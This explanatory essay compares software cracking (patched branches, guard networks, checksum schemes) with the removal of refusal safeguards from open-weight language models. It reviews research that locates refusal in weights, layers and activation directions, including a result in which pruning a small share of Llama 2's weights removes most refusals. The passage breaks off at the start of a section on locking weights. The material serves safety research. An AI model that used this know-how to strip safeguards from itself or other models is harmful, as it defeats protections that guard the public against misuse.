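# Software cracking as a model for removing safeguards from neural networks

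## How one changed instruction defeats a check, and what would have to be true of a neural network

Software cracking is the removal of copy protection or usage limits from a program by someone who has a copy but did not write it. Crackers use several methods, including stolen serial numbers, but the most common is a patch, a small change to the finished program that disables a protection check. The patch often changes only one machine instruction.

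Developers train large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Researchers call this behaviour refusal. Some developers also publish their models in a form that anyone can download and change. Researchers have traced refusal in several of these models to specific parts, which suggests that a model might contain something like the one instruction that decides the outcome of a software check. How well the comparison with cracking holds depends on whether a neural network shares the features that made the crack work.

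### The branch at the end of the check

Chang and Atallah (2001), in *Protecting Software Code By Guards*, describe how crackers typically defeat a program that requires online registration. The program asks the user for a serial number. It computes some function of that number, computes the same function of the true one, and compares the results, all as stealthily as its programmers could manage. The routine may be long and hard to follow. But it ends in a yes or a no, and the program has to act on the answer. It does so with a single instruction, typically a conditional branch, which sends the program one way or another depending on a test. In outline:

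```
passed = long_secret_check(serial_number)
if not passed: stop
run_the_program
```

The cracker needs to change only the second line. Chang and Atallah give two replacements for it: an unconditional jump, which always goes to the chosen place, or a run of no-ops, instructions that do nothing, so that execution continues to whatever comes next. No-ops work if the branch leads to "stop" and the program proper comes next. If the branch leads to the program proper and "stop" comes next, the cracker needs the jump. Either way, the first line still runs and computes the correct answer, but nothing uses it. The long check is wasted because its result could take effect only through the branch, which Chang and Atallah call a "single point of failure".

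An even smaller example appears in *Man-At-The-End* (2014), a set of lecture slides by the computer scientist Christian Collberg. The slides show a program that aborts if today's date is later than its licence allows. In the tampered copy, the condition is replaced with "false", so that abort never happens. *Securing Conditional Branches in the Presence of Fault Attacks* (2018) points out that conditional branches also determine whether a system accepts a password, treats a signature as valid or lets a user into a privileged function. The attackers in that paper disturb the hardware so that the processor takes the wrong branch, without editing the program. One practical defence is to test the condition again after the branch.

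### Four conditions behind the crack

The registration crack works because four things are true at once.

1. The cracker can edit the code.
2. The cracker can find the part that decides.
3. The cracker can change that part without harming the rest of the program.
4. Changing that part is enough, because nothing else enforces the rule.

A neural network, or any other system with a safeguard, can be cracked in the same way only to the extent that the same four conditions hold for it.

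The cracker can edit the program because it runs on the cracker's own machine. Collberg's title comes from the term for this situation, a man-at-the-end attack, in which the adversary has the device and can take apart or alter anything on it. If the developer had kept the useful part of the program on a server and sent customers only the results, the cracker would have had nothing to patch.

Finding the branch takes skill, but the cracker can inspect the program in detail and test each change quickly. Every instruction has an address and a published meaning, and debuggers let the cracker follow the program step by step. Collberg draws the work as a loop of analysing, modifying, testing and asking whether it worked. After a failed attempt, the cracker has to do little more than restart the program.

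The change does no damage for two reasons. Chang and Atallah report that many commercial schemes put the whole protection into one module that is only loosely attached to the program. No-ops can also fill exactly the space the old instruction took up, so everything after it keeps the same address.

Changing the instruction must also be enough to make the program work. This condition is the easiest to overlook because the example meets it automatically. Suppose the developer had used the serial number as a key to decrypt part of the program. A cracker could then find and remove the final test, but that part would still be encrypted. Chang and Atallah instead propose a network of small checks, called guards, that protect the program and one another.

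If changing a part is enough to remove a safeguard, the safeguard cannot work without that part, so the part is necessary. Being sufficient to produce the safeguard is a different property. An experimenter who copies some components from a model that refuses into one that does not, and sees refusal appear, has evidence that those components are sufficient. They may still not be necessary, because the original model might have a second mechanism that keeps it refusing after the first is removed.

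All four conditions are also matters of degree. Chang and Atallah regard perfect protection as apparently impossible, because a cracker with enough time could study a program and rewrite it from scratch. They aim instead to make cracking harder, and note that many developers only need protection to last while a new product sells. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (2023), a survey of 571 papers, found no universally accepted way to measure the strength of a protection, partly because attackers with full control of the machine can reach their goal in so many ways. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude, much as Chang and Atallah did for software, that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any neural network, so developers can realistically hope only to make removing them laborious.

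### What a language model computes

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same while the model is in use. The activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, and they are different for every input. The weights correspond roughly to a program file, and the activations to the values in memory while the program runs.

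Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a running list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds its result to. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

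A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens; it consists of several attention heads that work side by side, each of which reads from the stream at some tokens and writes to the stream at another. The MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron", also known as the feed-forward part) works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's list by a table of weights to get a much longer list, puts each entry through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result back down to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of such models, write a layer's effect, leaving out a rescaling step, as

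$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after that layer's attention part has added its output. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the numbers that represent the input and everything the model's parts have added so far. To write any text, including a refusal, the model converts the stream after the last layer into a probability for each possible next token, picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

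Nothing in this calculation looks like the second line of the registration program. A standard transformer carries out the same multiplications and additions in the same order whether the request is for a cake recipe or a nerve agent, and only the numbers differ. The closest thing to a branch is the non-linear function in the MLP part, which in the original transformer lets positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. But a large model applies this function in a huge number of places, and each result only contributes a term to a sum. Some recent models, known as mixtures of experts, do send each token to a few MLP blocks out of many, but they compute that choice from learned weights, separately for every token at every such layer.

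A network also has nothing as convenient as an instruction's address. Information in the residual stream lies along directions, which are particular combinations of the entries in the list. If $r$ is a direction of length one, the dot product $r \cdot h$ measures how far the stream $h$ points that way. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole space, along with every table of weights that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So a direction the model uses need not line up with any single entry. Any layer may add to the stream along that direction, and what it adds stays there until another layer deletes it.

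Disabling a neuron involved in refusal could also damage other abilities, because neurons often have several functions, whereas the branch in the registration program had only one. Barez and colleagues describe how individual neurons respond strongly to concepts that seem unrelated to a human observer. One likely reason is the limited space in the residual stream, through which neurons in different layers communicate. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the entries of the residual stream by about a hundred to one. Whether someone can disable a particular neuron without damaging other abilities therefore has to be measured case by case.

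Elhage and colleagues set out to reverse engineer transformers, which they compared to a programmer working back from a finished binary to readable source code. They began with toy models of at most two layers and no MLP parts, when GPT-3 had 96 layers. Five years later, Barez and colleagues report that an analysis may still find one genuine pathway behind a behaviour and miss the others. A cracker who has found the right branch can usually control the check reliably, but Barez and colleagues add that in a network, even finding a mechanism with good causal evidence behind it does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour.

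### Where refusal comes from

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This base model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In instruction fine-tuning, the examples pair requests with good answers, and the good answer to a harmful request is a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training makes the language model more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer.

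Both methods work by slightly adjusting many weights to make the wanted answer more probable. Nobody writes a rule against helping with weapons or decides which weights will produce the refusal. If refusal turns out to depend on a small part of the network, researchers have to discover this after training.

A base model and its fine-tuned version share the same architecture, so any difference in their behaviour must come from their weights. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to study a trained ability by copying selected weights from the fine-tuned model into the base model and measuring how much of the ability transfers. But the training that teaches a model to refuse usually also teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and the same set of small weight changes produces all of these behaviours.

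### A filter beside the model, a safeguard in the weights

Some protections on AI systems work outside the model's own weights. Many systems run a filter alongside the model, a separate program that screens the user's request or the model's answer. The filter may itself be a sophisticated neural network, but ordinary code still checks its result and blocks the answer if the filter flags a problem. That check is a conditional branch, so the software cracking model applies to it directly.

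The image generator Stable Diffusion, released publicly in 2022, came with a filter of this kind. A second network compared each finished picture with a stored list of unwanted concepts, and the surrounding code blacked out the picture if the match was too close. That code ran on the user's own computer, so the user could disable the filter by editing it.

Casper and colleagues call external filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the same word. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, still recommends shipping such filters because they prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated attackers and give other developers something to build on.

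When a safeguard is in a neural network's weights, the calculation that would have produced a harmful answer produces a refusal instead, using the same weights. Unlike a software check, such a safeguard produces no separate result that a later line of code could ignore. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of safeguard, noting that malicious users of an open model can remove protective code or undo earlier safety training. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) divides safeguards into four kinds: limits on what a model can do, training that shapes how it behaves, controls such as filters, and rules about who gets access. Only the first two are in the weights.

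The last two kinds do not apply to a model that anyone can download. Tse and colleagues conclude that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release, although they also put considerable trust in keeping hazardous material out of the training data.

### Who can edit the weights

Changing particular numbers in a model's weights requires having the file that contains them. Companies with closed models keep this file on their own machines, like a program that stays on the server, and users send text and get text back. A user may still find a wording that gets a harmful answer out of the model, but that resembles finding a serial number that the check wrongly accepts, which leaves the check itself unchanged.

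The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are freely available for download. Anyone who downloads them is in the same position as a software cracker, with a complete copy on their own machine.

Some companies let customers submit training examples and then fine-tune a private copy of a closed model on them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the risk of losing safeguards through fine-tuning extends to closed models, because most commercial providers offer such a service. This is a fair objection to any claim that outsiders cannot influence closed weights. But the provider makes the change and can inspect the examples first, while the customer can neither see the weights nor choose which ones change. Someone who wants to alter one chosen part of the network, as a cracker alters one chosen instruction, still needs the weights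 file.

Once users hold the model file, the developer also can't take it back. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, the company went back to the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which Casper and colleagues put at over three million downloads a month. Only one person has to succeed in removing the safeguards, because others can use the altered copy. Chang and Atallah describe crackers sharing modified programs, and Tse and colleagues describe the same practice for models, where one altered version can reach many users who could never have made it. The resources required limit this somewhat, since the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, whereas the registration crack needed only a home computer.

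### What "localised" can mean

Researchers who say that refusal is localised are close to saying that it has something like a deciding branch. In a program, that branch would be an instruction. A network has several kinds of parts, and a safeguard can involve few parts of one kind but many of another.

The part might be a few weights, a small share of the individual numbers in the file, possibly scattered across the whole model. This sense is the closest to a single changed instruction. Sun and colleagues warn that evidence from activations alone cannot establish it, because a component that looks decisive during a run may only gather and amplify signals that began elsewhere. They studied instruction following, not refusal, and found that the signals likely began in shallow layers, attention heads in the middle collected and routed them, and later parts turned them into an answer. The collecting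 point may still be the interesting one for the comparison with cracking, because changing the branch in the registration program defeated the check even though the branch contained none of the logic for checking a serial number.

The part might instead be a few layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports transplanting weights between models in two model families. Refusal transferred mostly with the MLP weights, and a band of layers in the middle of the network stood out repeatedly. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) identifies attention heads that write along a direction shared by refusals of harmful requests and refusals of questions the model does not know the answer to. The highest-scoring heads were in the last fifth of the network in two of the three models, but were spread over a much wider range of depths in the third.

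The finding of middle layers in one paper and late layers in the other need not conflict, because the experiments tested different things. The first tested which weights carry refusal with them when transplanted, and the second tested which heads contribute to a particular shared signal. A cracker needs to know which parts refusal cannot work without, and neither experiment quite shows that. The transplant is evidence that the moved weights are sufficient for refusal, but not that refusal depends on them. Switching off the selected heads weakened the shared signal more than switching off random ones, but the second paper states explicitly that this does not establish a complete causal circuit.

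A third kind of part is a single direction in activation space. Researchers call a direction a refusal direction when harmful and harmless requests differ along it and moving the activations along it affects whether the model refuses. Such a direction is not stored in any one place in the file, because every layer can add to the residual stream and weights throughout the model may contribute to it. A safeguard that occupies one direction in the activations can therefore be spread over a large part of the weights. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusal may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

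Finally, the safeguard may be concentrated in the first few words of the answer. Refusals tend to open with stock phrases of apology or inability, and a model chooses each token based on those before it. If safety training mainly made such openings more likely and left the model's later choices much as they were, the protection would depend on a short stretch of output, however many weights, layers or directions produced it. A map of the network's components could miss this. Only a token-by-token comparison of the model's predictions before and after safety training would show it.

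## Many checks that protect one another: guards in software

The registration program was easy to crack because a single branch decided the outcome. The guards that Chang and Atallah proposed are meant to remove this weakness by spreading the protection through the program. In *A Survey of Anti-Tamper Technologies*, Bryant, Atallah and Stytz (2004) argue that a program should have many simple defences that support each other, because a single defence, however elaborate, gives the cracker only one thing to find and disable.

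Chang and Atallah describe two useful kinds of guard. A checksumming guard combines the bytes of a stretch of the program into a single number, the checksum, while the program runs. It then compares this with the checksum of the same stretch when the developer built the program. If someone has since changed an instruction there, the numbers will normally differ. The developer can have the guard log the event or stop the program, but Chang and Atallah prefer a crash some time later that is hard to trace back to the guard.

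Their sample guard does this without testing whether the check passed, so it has no yes-or-no branch for a cracker to reverse. It subtracts the expected checksum from a value the program needs to find its own data, then adds the bytes of the protected code to that value. If the code is intact, the two cancel out and the program continues normally. If the code has changed, the value is wrong and the program soon malfunctions.

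A repairing guard overwrites a stretch of code with a clean copy stored elsewhere, just before the program uses that code. This removes the cracker's change, so the program runs as if nobody had touched it.

### The guard graph

Chang and Atallah draw a network of guards as a graph, with an arrow from each guard to whatever it protects. Their example has two sensitive regions of code, C1 and C2, and five guards, G1 to G5. G3 repairs C1 before C1 runs, and G1 and G5 each checksum the repaired version. A cracker who changes C1 and stops G3 from repairing it must still get past both checksums, and G2 undoes any change to G5 before G5 runs.

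A repairing guard must always run before the program reaches the protected code, and a checksumming guard must run while that code is in memory. Many arrangements of guards meet these requirements, especially in a large program. A developer can therefore give different customers copies with different arrangements, so that a crack for one copy doesn't work on the others.

In a simple chain of guards, each guard protects the next but nothing protects the first, so a cracker can begin there. A guard cycle closes the chain into a ring, and Chang and Atallah argue that a cracker has to disable all the guards in the ring at the same time. They extend the idea to any strongly connected graph, in which every guard protects every other guard, either directly or through others. They claim that the effort of attacking such a graph grows in proportion to the number of guards.

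They discuss security only informally and don't prove this claim, but part of it follows from a short argument. Suppose the cracker has changed some guards and left at least one intact. Because the graph is strongly connected, a path of arrows leads from the intact guard to a changed one. Somewhere along that path, an intact guard protects a changed guard and will detect the change when it runs. So the cracker has to deal with every guard before any remaining guard runs.

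Morse and Kozsik (2026), in *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code*, gave a computer-checked proof of a result of this kind for programs whose checksum routines rewrite themselves as they run. They proved that if an altered piece of protected code ever runs, an alarm goes off at some point, though possibly only after that code has run. The proof needs eleven assumptions, which include strong connectivity and at least one checksum routine that stays unmodified. Morse and Kozsik also proved that none of the eleven can be dropped, by constructing for each one a system that satisfies the other ten and still loses to an attacker. The theorem therefore shows that an incomplete attack fails, but it does not measure how hard a complete one would be.

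Guard cycles are also hard to build, because every checksum in the cycle depends on all the others. Each guard contains the expected checksum of the next one, and that stored number is part of the code that the previous guard checks. Chang and Atallah write that they solved this problem but left out the solution for lack of space. Dodd (2001), in *Keeping the Pirates at Bay*, describes how the game studio Insomniac handled a similar circularity. The programmers chose the checksum in advance and then set a few bits in the middle of the data to make the data produce it. A cracker could use the same trick to cancel out a change, so the studio ran several checksums over overlapping parts of the data. Morse and Kozsik's theorem also depends on the assumption that no such cancelling change occurs.

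### What guards cost

Chang and Atallah built a system that automatically inserts guards into finished Windows programs. They tried it on gzip, which compresses files, disasm, which translates machine code into readable form, and avi2mpg, which converts video. They counted how many guards fitted into each program without making its file larger, and measured how much guards slowed the programs down. The running-time figures below are for the most guards tested for speed in each program: 25 for gzip, 70 for disasm and 136 for avi2mpg.

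| Program | Guards that fit in the file | Average size | Guards reached in a typical run | Extra running time, each guard runs once | Extra running time, guards run whenever reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 25 | 76 bytes | 13 of 25 | 4.1% | 21.7% |
| disasm | 70 | 75 bytes | 50 of 70 | 4.9% | 32.2% |
| avi2mpg | 144 | 78 bytes | 12 of 136 | 0.7% | 5.7% |

The system placed the guards at random, so some ended up inside loops and repeated the same check. Letting each guard run only once removed most of the overhead.

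Only 12 of the 136 guards in avi2mpg ran in a typical session. A guard that doesn't run detects nothing, so a program can have much less protection at any one time than if all its guards were running. But a cracker who tests an altered program briefly may miss guards that would run later. Atallah planned to exploit this. In *Purdue marshals new approach to protect software*, a 2002 university news release carried by innovations-report, he describes installing 100 guards and keeping only 10 active at a time, with the active group changing constantly.

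None of these measurements shows how well the guards resist an attack. Chang and Atallah report no attempt to crack the guarded programs, and base their claim that guards are easy to add and hard to remove on their own experience. They also had a commercial interest. Both list Arxan Technologies as an affiliation, and a footnote states that Purdue University had filed for a patent on the method and licensed it to Arxan. By the time investors bought the company in 2013, its technology was in more than 200 million devices (Hollinger, 2013, *Arxan Technologies Developed by Purdue Computer Science Professors Announcement*). That is good evidence of demand, but not of how long the protection lasted against people who tried to break it. The survey by Bryant and colleagues, which also recommends guards, has the same connection, since Atallah co-founded Arxan and Bryant worked there.

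### Twenty-five checks with one answer

The number of checks matters only if the checks are independent. Suppose a developer wants a program to test its licence in 25 places, the same number as the guards in gzip. Here are two ways to do it:

```
SEPARATE CHECKS
at each of 25 places:
    run this place's own copy of the check
    if it fails: stop

ONE STORED ANSWER
once, at the start:
    passed = check(serial_number)
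at each of 25 places:
    if not passed: stop
```

A cracker has to make 25 changes to defeat 25 separate checks. If the program instead stores one answer in `passed` and branches on it in 25 places, the cracker only has to change the line that sets `passed`, and all 25 branches then let the program continue.

Calling one shared function from 25 places would have created the same weakness because, as Dodd explains, a cracker would have had to remove the function only once. Insomniac's programmers instead copied the checksum code into each place that used it, so a cracker had to remove every copy.

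Checks can also share the code that responds to them. In *Delayed and Controlled Failures in Tamper-Resistant Software*, Tan, Chen and Jakubowski (2006) separate the code that detects tampering from the code that responds to it. They report that many successful attacks on commercial systems began with the response code, because developers had put most of their effort into hiding the detectors. If 25 good detectors all trigger the same alarm routine, a cracker can disable the alarm and leave the detectors alone. Tan and colleagues recommend using several responses, as independent of one another as possible, so that finding one doesn't help the cracker find the others.

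Their own response system corrupts a stored memory address that a different function will use later. The program crashes when that function uses the address, after the function that corrupted it has finished. A cracker who examines the program at that point finds what looks like an ordinary programming bug.

Guards can also share a dependency outside the program. Checksumming guards all rely on the machine they run on, and *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance* (Wurster, Van Oorschot and Somayaji, 2004) showed that this can make them fail together, including those of Chang and Atallah. *Strengthening Software Self-Checksumming via Self-Modifying Code* proposed a defence soon afterwards. More than twenty years later, Morse and Kozsik still offer no guarantee against an attacker who controls the operating system, unless the program can access an external clock.

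So a safeguard can operate in many places without being distributed. A distributed safeguard still works when any one small part is removed. The program with 25 branches fails this test because it depends on one stored answer. Similarly, when many components of a neural network seem to contribute to refusal, they may all depend on the same earlier signal or act through the same later one.

### Spreading a check and hiding it

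The original crack works because the cracker can find the part of the program that decides and needs to change only that part. Hiding a check makes that part harder to find, while spreading the check across the program increases the number of changes the cracker must make. In practice, the two are often combined.

De Sutter (2025), in *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria*, makes a related distinction for obfuscation, the practice of making code hard to understand. He uses "concealment" for how well a protection avoids being found or recognised, and "stubbornness" for how hard it is to undo once the attacker knows what to undo. One of his examples is a conditional branch that appears to lead to two places but always leads to one, because its condition is always true in a way that is hard to see. Such a protection can have strong concealment and almost no stubbornness,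 since an attacker may take a long time to work out that the condition is always true but can then make the branch unconditional with a single edit.

If a developer put identical guards in a thousand places, a cracker who recognised one could search for the rest automatically. Chang and Atallah therefore vary the instructions, so that guards with the same function look different.

Checksumming guards are also conspicuous because they have to read the program's instructions as data, which ordinary programs rarely do. *SIP Shaker* (2019) points out that this unusual behaviour can expose them, and concludes that programs with guards need obfuscation as well. Chang and Atallah also want to entangle the guards with the program's own code, so that a cracker who knows roughly where they are still can't cut them out without breaking something useful. Entanglement makes it harder to meet a third condition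 of the original crack, that the cracker can change the deciding part without harming the rest.

If a network of guards never changes, a cracker has unlimited time to map it. *Software Protection for Dynamically-Generated Code* (Ghosh, Hiser and Davidson, 2013) describes a system that builds the network while the program runs. Every two seconds, the system discards the running code and generates it again with new guards in different places. In tests with seven guards covering each memory location, this increased running time by less than 10%.

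### The graph game

Dedić, Jakubowski and Venkatesan (2007), in *A Graph Game Model for Software Tamper Protection*, tried to calculate how much work a cracker would face from checks that are spread out and hidden. They model a program as $n$ blocks of code, connected wherever the program can jump from one to another, and treat running it as a random walk between blocks. Some blocks contain copies of the licence test. The developer also adds $k$ tamper checks and ties each to $s$ randomly chosen blocks.

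A tamper check goes off only if the attacker has altered all $s$ of its blocks, and the program crashes only after a set number of checks have gone off. These thresholds deprive the attacker of information. If every alteration caused an immediate crash, the attacker could change one block at a time and learn from each attempt where the protection was.

At each step, the attacker can let the current block run normally, tamper with it, or restart the program. The attacker can also guess which $s$ blocks belong to a check, and a correct guess permanently disables that check. To win, the attacker must keep the program running for a required number of steps without a crash, while tampering with every block it reaches that contains the licence test.

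Dedić and colleagues work through a case in which every block contains the licence test, tampering never goes undetected, and the program crashes when half the checks have gone off. If the attacker has altered a fraction $\mu$ of the blocks, the chance that a given check has had all its blocks altered is about $\mu^s$. For large $s$,

$$\left(1-\frac{2}{s}\right)^s \approx e^{-2} \approx 0.14 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(1-\frac{1}{2s}\right)^s \approx e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$$

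If $s = 10$, only about one check in nine should have gone off when the attacker has altered 80% of the blocks, and the program is still running. At 95%, about three in five should have gone off, which is more than half, so the program crashes. By then the attacker has changed nearly every block, and learns very little from the crash about which blocks belong to the same check.

An attacker could still look for patterns across many crashes. Dedić and colleagues analyse two strategies. In the first, the attacker keeps a tally of every set of $s$ blocks they had altered before a crash, which takes on the order of $n^s$ operations. In the second, the attacker looks for sets they had altered before every crash, which takes at least about $n^s\varepsilon^4$ operations to succeed with probability $\varepsilon$. With 1,000 blocks and ten blocks per check, the tally alone would require about $10^{29}$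 updates.

This is much faster growth than Chang and Atallah claimed. They said that doubling the number of guards roughly doubles the work. In the graph game, tying each check to one more block multiplies the work of the tally by roughly $n$.

But nearly all of this difficulty lies in finding the checks. Suppose the program has 1,000 blocks and 1,000 checks, and the attacker obtains a list of which blocks belong to which check. The attacker can then disable 501 checks with 501 correct guesses. A crash requires 500 checks and only 499 remain, so the attacker can tamper with every block. The enormous figure therefore measures how well the checks are hidden. Once they are exposed, the attacker's work is again roughly proportional to their number.

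The calculation also rests on five assumptions, which Dedić and colleagues call idealised:

- the program moves through its blocks like a random walk;
- small stretches of code and data look random to an observer;
- tampering sets off the checks attached to the tampered code;
- enough failed checks cause a crash;
- the attacker can stop a check only by identifying all the places that start it.

The last assumption rules out a shared weakness like the single stored answer. If all the checks depended on one routine, the attacker could disable that routine instead of playing the game. Dedić and colleagues derive their figures for only two strategies, so another strategy might do better. They describe their result as a heuristic estimate and expect later work to make the model more realistic.

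### How long protection has to last

Chang and Atallah aimed only to delay crackers, because a patient one could eventually rewrite the whole program. Researchers in the field still have the same aim. De Sutter also considers complete prevention impossible with current practical methods, and describes the goal as making an attack cost more than it brings in.

The researcher William Volckmann estimated the value of delaying a crack by studying 86 computer games released between 2014 and 2022 with Denuvo, a commercial protection system. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports that a game cracked in its first week earned about 20% less than it would have if the protection had held, and a game cracked after six weeks lost about 5%. TechSpot reports that he found essentially no loss if the protection held for at least twelve weeks. Delay is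 this valuable because games earn so much of their money early. It would be less useful for a safeguard against a danger that does not fade with time.

Dodd describes how layered protection delayed the cracking of *Spyro: Year of the Dragon*, a PlayStation game from Insomniac. Crackers had broken the studio's previous game, *Spyro 2*, in a little over a week. Its copy protection checked for an original disc, but nothing detected changes to the program. For the new game, Insomniac added checksums throughout the code, and separately loaded parts of the program checked one another. Crackers took more than two months to release a working patch, and another month to release one for the European version. According to Dodd, most games make 30 to 50% of their total sales in the first two months.

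The protection had four layers, including the copy protection, which took effect at different points in the game. Some responses were deliberately hard to notice. The game would take away eggs and gems the player had collected and needed for later levels, usually in a level other than the current one. Crackers released patches that seemed to work, and players argued about whether a patch was faulty or they had copied the disc badly. The work took one programmer three to four weeks, slightly less than 2% of the programming time budgeted for the game. It also made testing harder, since the protection's effects were almost indistinguishable from real bugs.

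Comparing one game with its predecessor gives only weak evidence of how much of the delay came from the checksums. *Year of the Dragon* was a high-profile release, and Dodd suspects that a harder challenge also attracts more effort from crackers. The crackers never removed all the checksums. Dodd doesn't know exactly how they got around them, but he believes the weakness was the copy protection, which ran only once, when the game started. Each test needed exclusive use of the disc drive for about ten seconds, too long to repeat while a player waited for a level to load. He recommends that other developers run the copy protection as often as practical, from independent copies of the code.

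## The weights that carry refusal: removal, freezing and transplantation

A developer who puts guards into a program knows where each one is and what it protects. Nobody starts with that knowledge about a model's refusal, so researchers have to experiment to find which weights it depends on. They have removed weights to see whether a model still refuses, locked weights to see whether refusal survives further training, and copied weights into a model that doesn't refuse to see whether that model starts refusing.

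### Removing weights

Later papers often start from an experiment reported in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). Wei, Huang and colleagues looked for weights that matter to refusal but not to ordinary tasks, and tested how models behaved without them. They used the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 chat, a family of open-weight models that Meta released in 2023.

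To measure safety, they gave each model 100 harmful requests and calculated its harmful compliance, the share it answered instead of refusing. To measure utility, they averaged each model's accuracy on six standard sets of questions covering reading, common sense and school science.

Removing less than 3% of the smaller model's weights raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0 to over 90%, while its accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.51. Removing other sets of weights of about the same size raised compliance to between 70 and 87%, with accuracy no higher than 0.53. When Wei and colleagues removed less than 1% of the weights, the model still refused at least 79 of the 100 requests in every case they list.

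Guessing would score about 0.375, because three of the six question sets have two possible answers and the other three usually have four. The drop from 0.58 to 0.51 therefore means the altered model lost roughly a third of its advantage over guessing, so "utility mostly kept" is still a fair description.

Accuracy fell much further when Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most to refusal without sparing those that ordinary tasks also use. Refusal disappeared again, but accuracy dropped to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Together, the two results show how much refusal depends on weights that the model also uses for other tasks. To refuse a request for help with fraud, a model must interpret the request, identify fraud as harmful, and write a suitable reply. The weights that help it read and write also serve many other purposes. Refusal can therefore be separated from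 ordinary ability only in part, and only after a search designed to spare the shared weights, which the cracker of the registration program did not need.

Wei and colleagues counted an answer as harmful compliance if it contained none of the usual refusal phrases. An incoherent answer with no such phrases would also count, and the researchers point out that careless removal can damage a model's grammar. The model that scored 0.35 may have refused less partly because it could no longer write properly. Even for the more selective removal, counting phrases can't distinguish a useful harmful answer from a useless one, so the figure of over 90% may overstate how much the model helped.

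Wei and colleagues repeated the search with ranks instead of single weights. Ranks are simpler tables that add up to the full table of weights, and each can involve every entry in it. Removing about 2.5% of the ranks raised the smaller model's harmful compliance to about 70% and left its accuracy at 0.58. Ranks separated refusal from ordinary ability more cleanly than single weights did, but removing them left more refusals intact.

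Information about whether a request is harmful is present in far more of the network than refusal seems to depend on. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the smaller model's 1,024 attention heads. For about half of the heads, the classifier distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones more than 95% of the time. But switching off the heads with the best classifiers isolated refusal poorly, because it reduced the model's accuracy more for the same loss of refusal.

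### Whether the same weights turn up again

The deciding branch in a program stays at the same address after a cracker has found it. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested whether the weights behind refusal are as stable. They repeated published searches, including the one by Wei and colleagues, with ten different sets of harmful requests. They divided the number of weights selected all ten times by the number selected at least once, so a perfectly stable region would score 1.

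The smaller Llama 2 chat model scored between 0.29 and 0.42 with the scoring method that Wei and colleagues mainly used. The score fell to between 0.17 and 0.24 after Li and colleagues excluded the weights that also mattered to ordinary tasks. They conclude that current methods don't reliably find a stable region.

The researchers' measure of stability is strict, since a weight that appears in nine of the ten selections but not the other counts against stability. Even the lowest score is far above chance, because ten random selections of 3% of the weights would almost certainly have no weight in common. The search therefore finds a core of weights that hardly depends on which requests the researchers use, and a much larger set that depends on them more heavily.

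Some of that variation comes from the subject of the requests. Li and colleagues also ran the search with requests on one topic at a time, such as drugs or cybercrime. The more similar two topics were, the more the selected weights overlapped, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. Some of the weights in any selection probably relate more to the topic than to refusal.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety training changes a model's weights in directions specific to safety. They subtracted the weights of five base models from those of their safety-trained versions and identified the main directions of the difference. If these directions are specific to safety, they should matter more in training the model to be harmful than in training it to do mathematics.

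To test this, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay along the chosen directions. Both kinds of training were more effective with the chosen directions than with random ones. They then trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers and removed the part of the weight change along the chosen directions. This made the models less harmful but also worse at mathematics. The pattern was the same when the original safety training had used only safety examples, so general instruction training can't be the whole explanation.

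This conflicts with the removal experiment less than it may seem to, because Ponkshe and colleagues took the directions in which training had moved the weights most, whereas Wei and colleagues searched for weights that ordinary tasks could do without. Most of what safety training changes may serve several purposes, but a determined search can still find a set of weights within it that is fairly specific to safety.

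### Locking weights during further training

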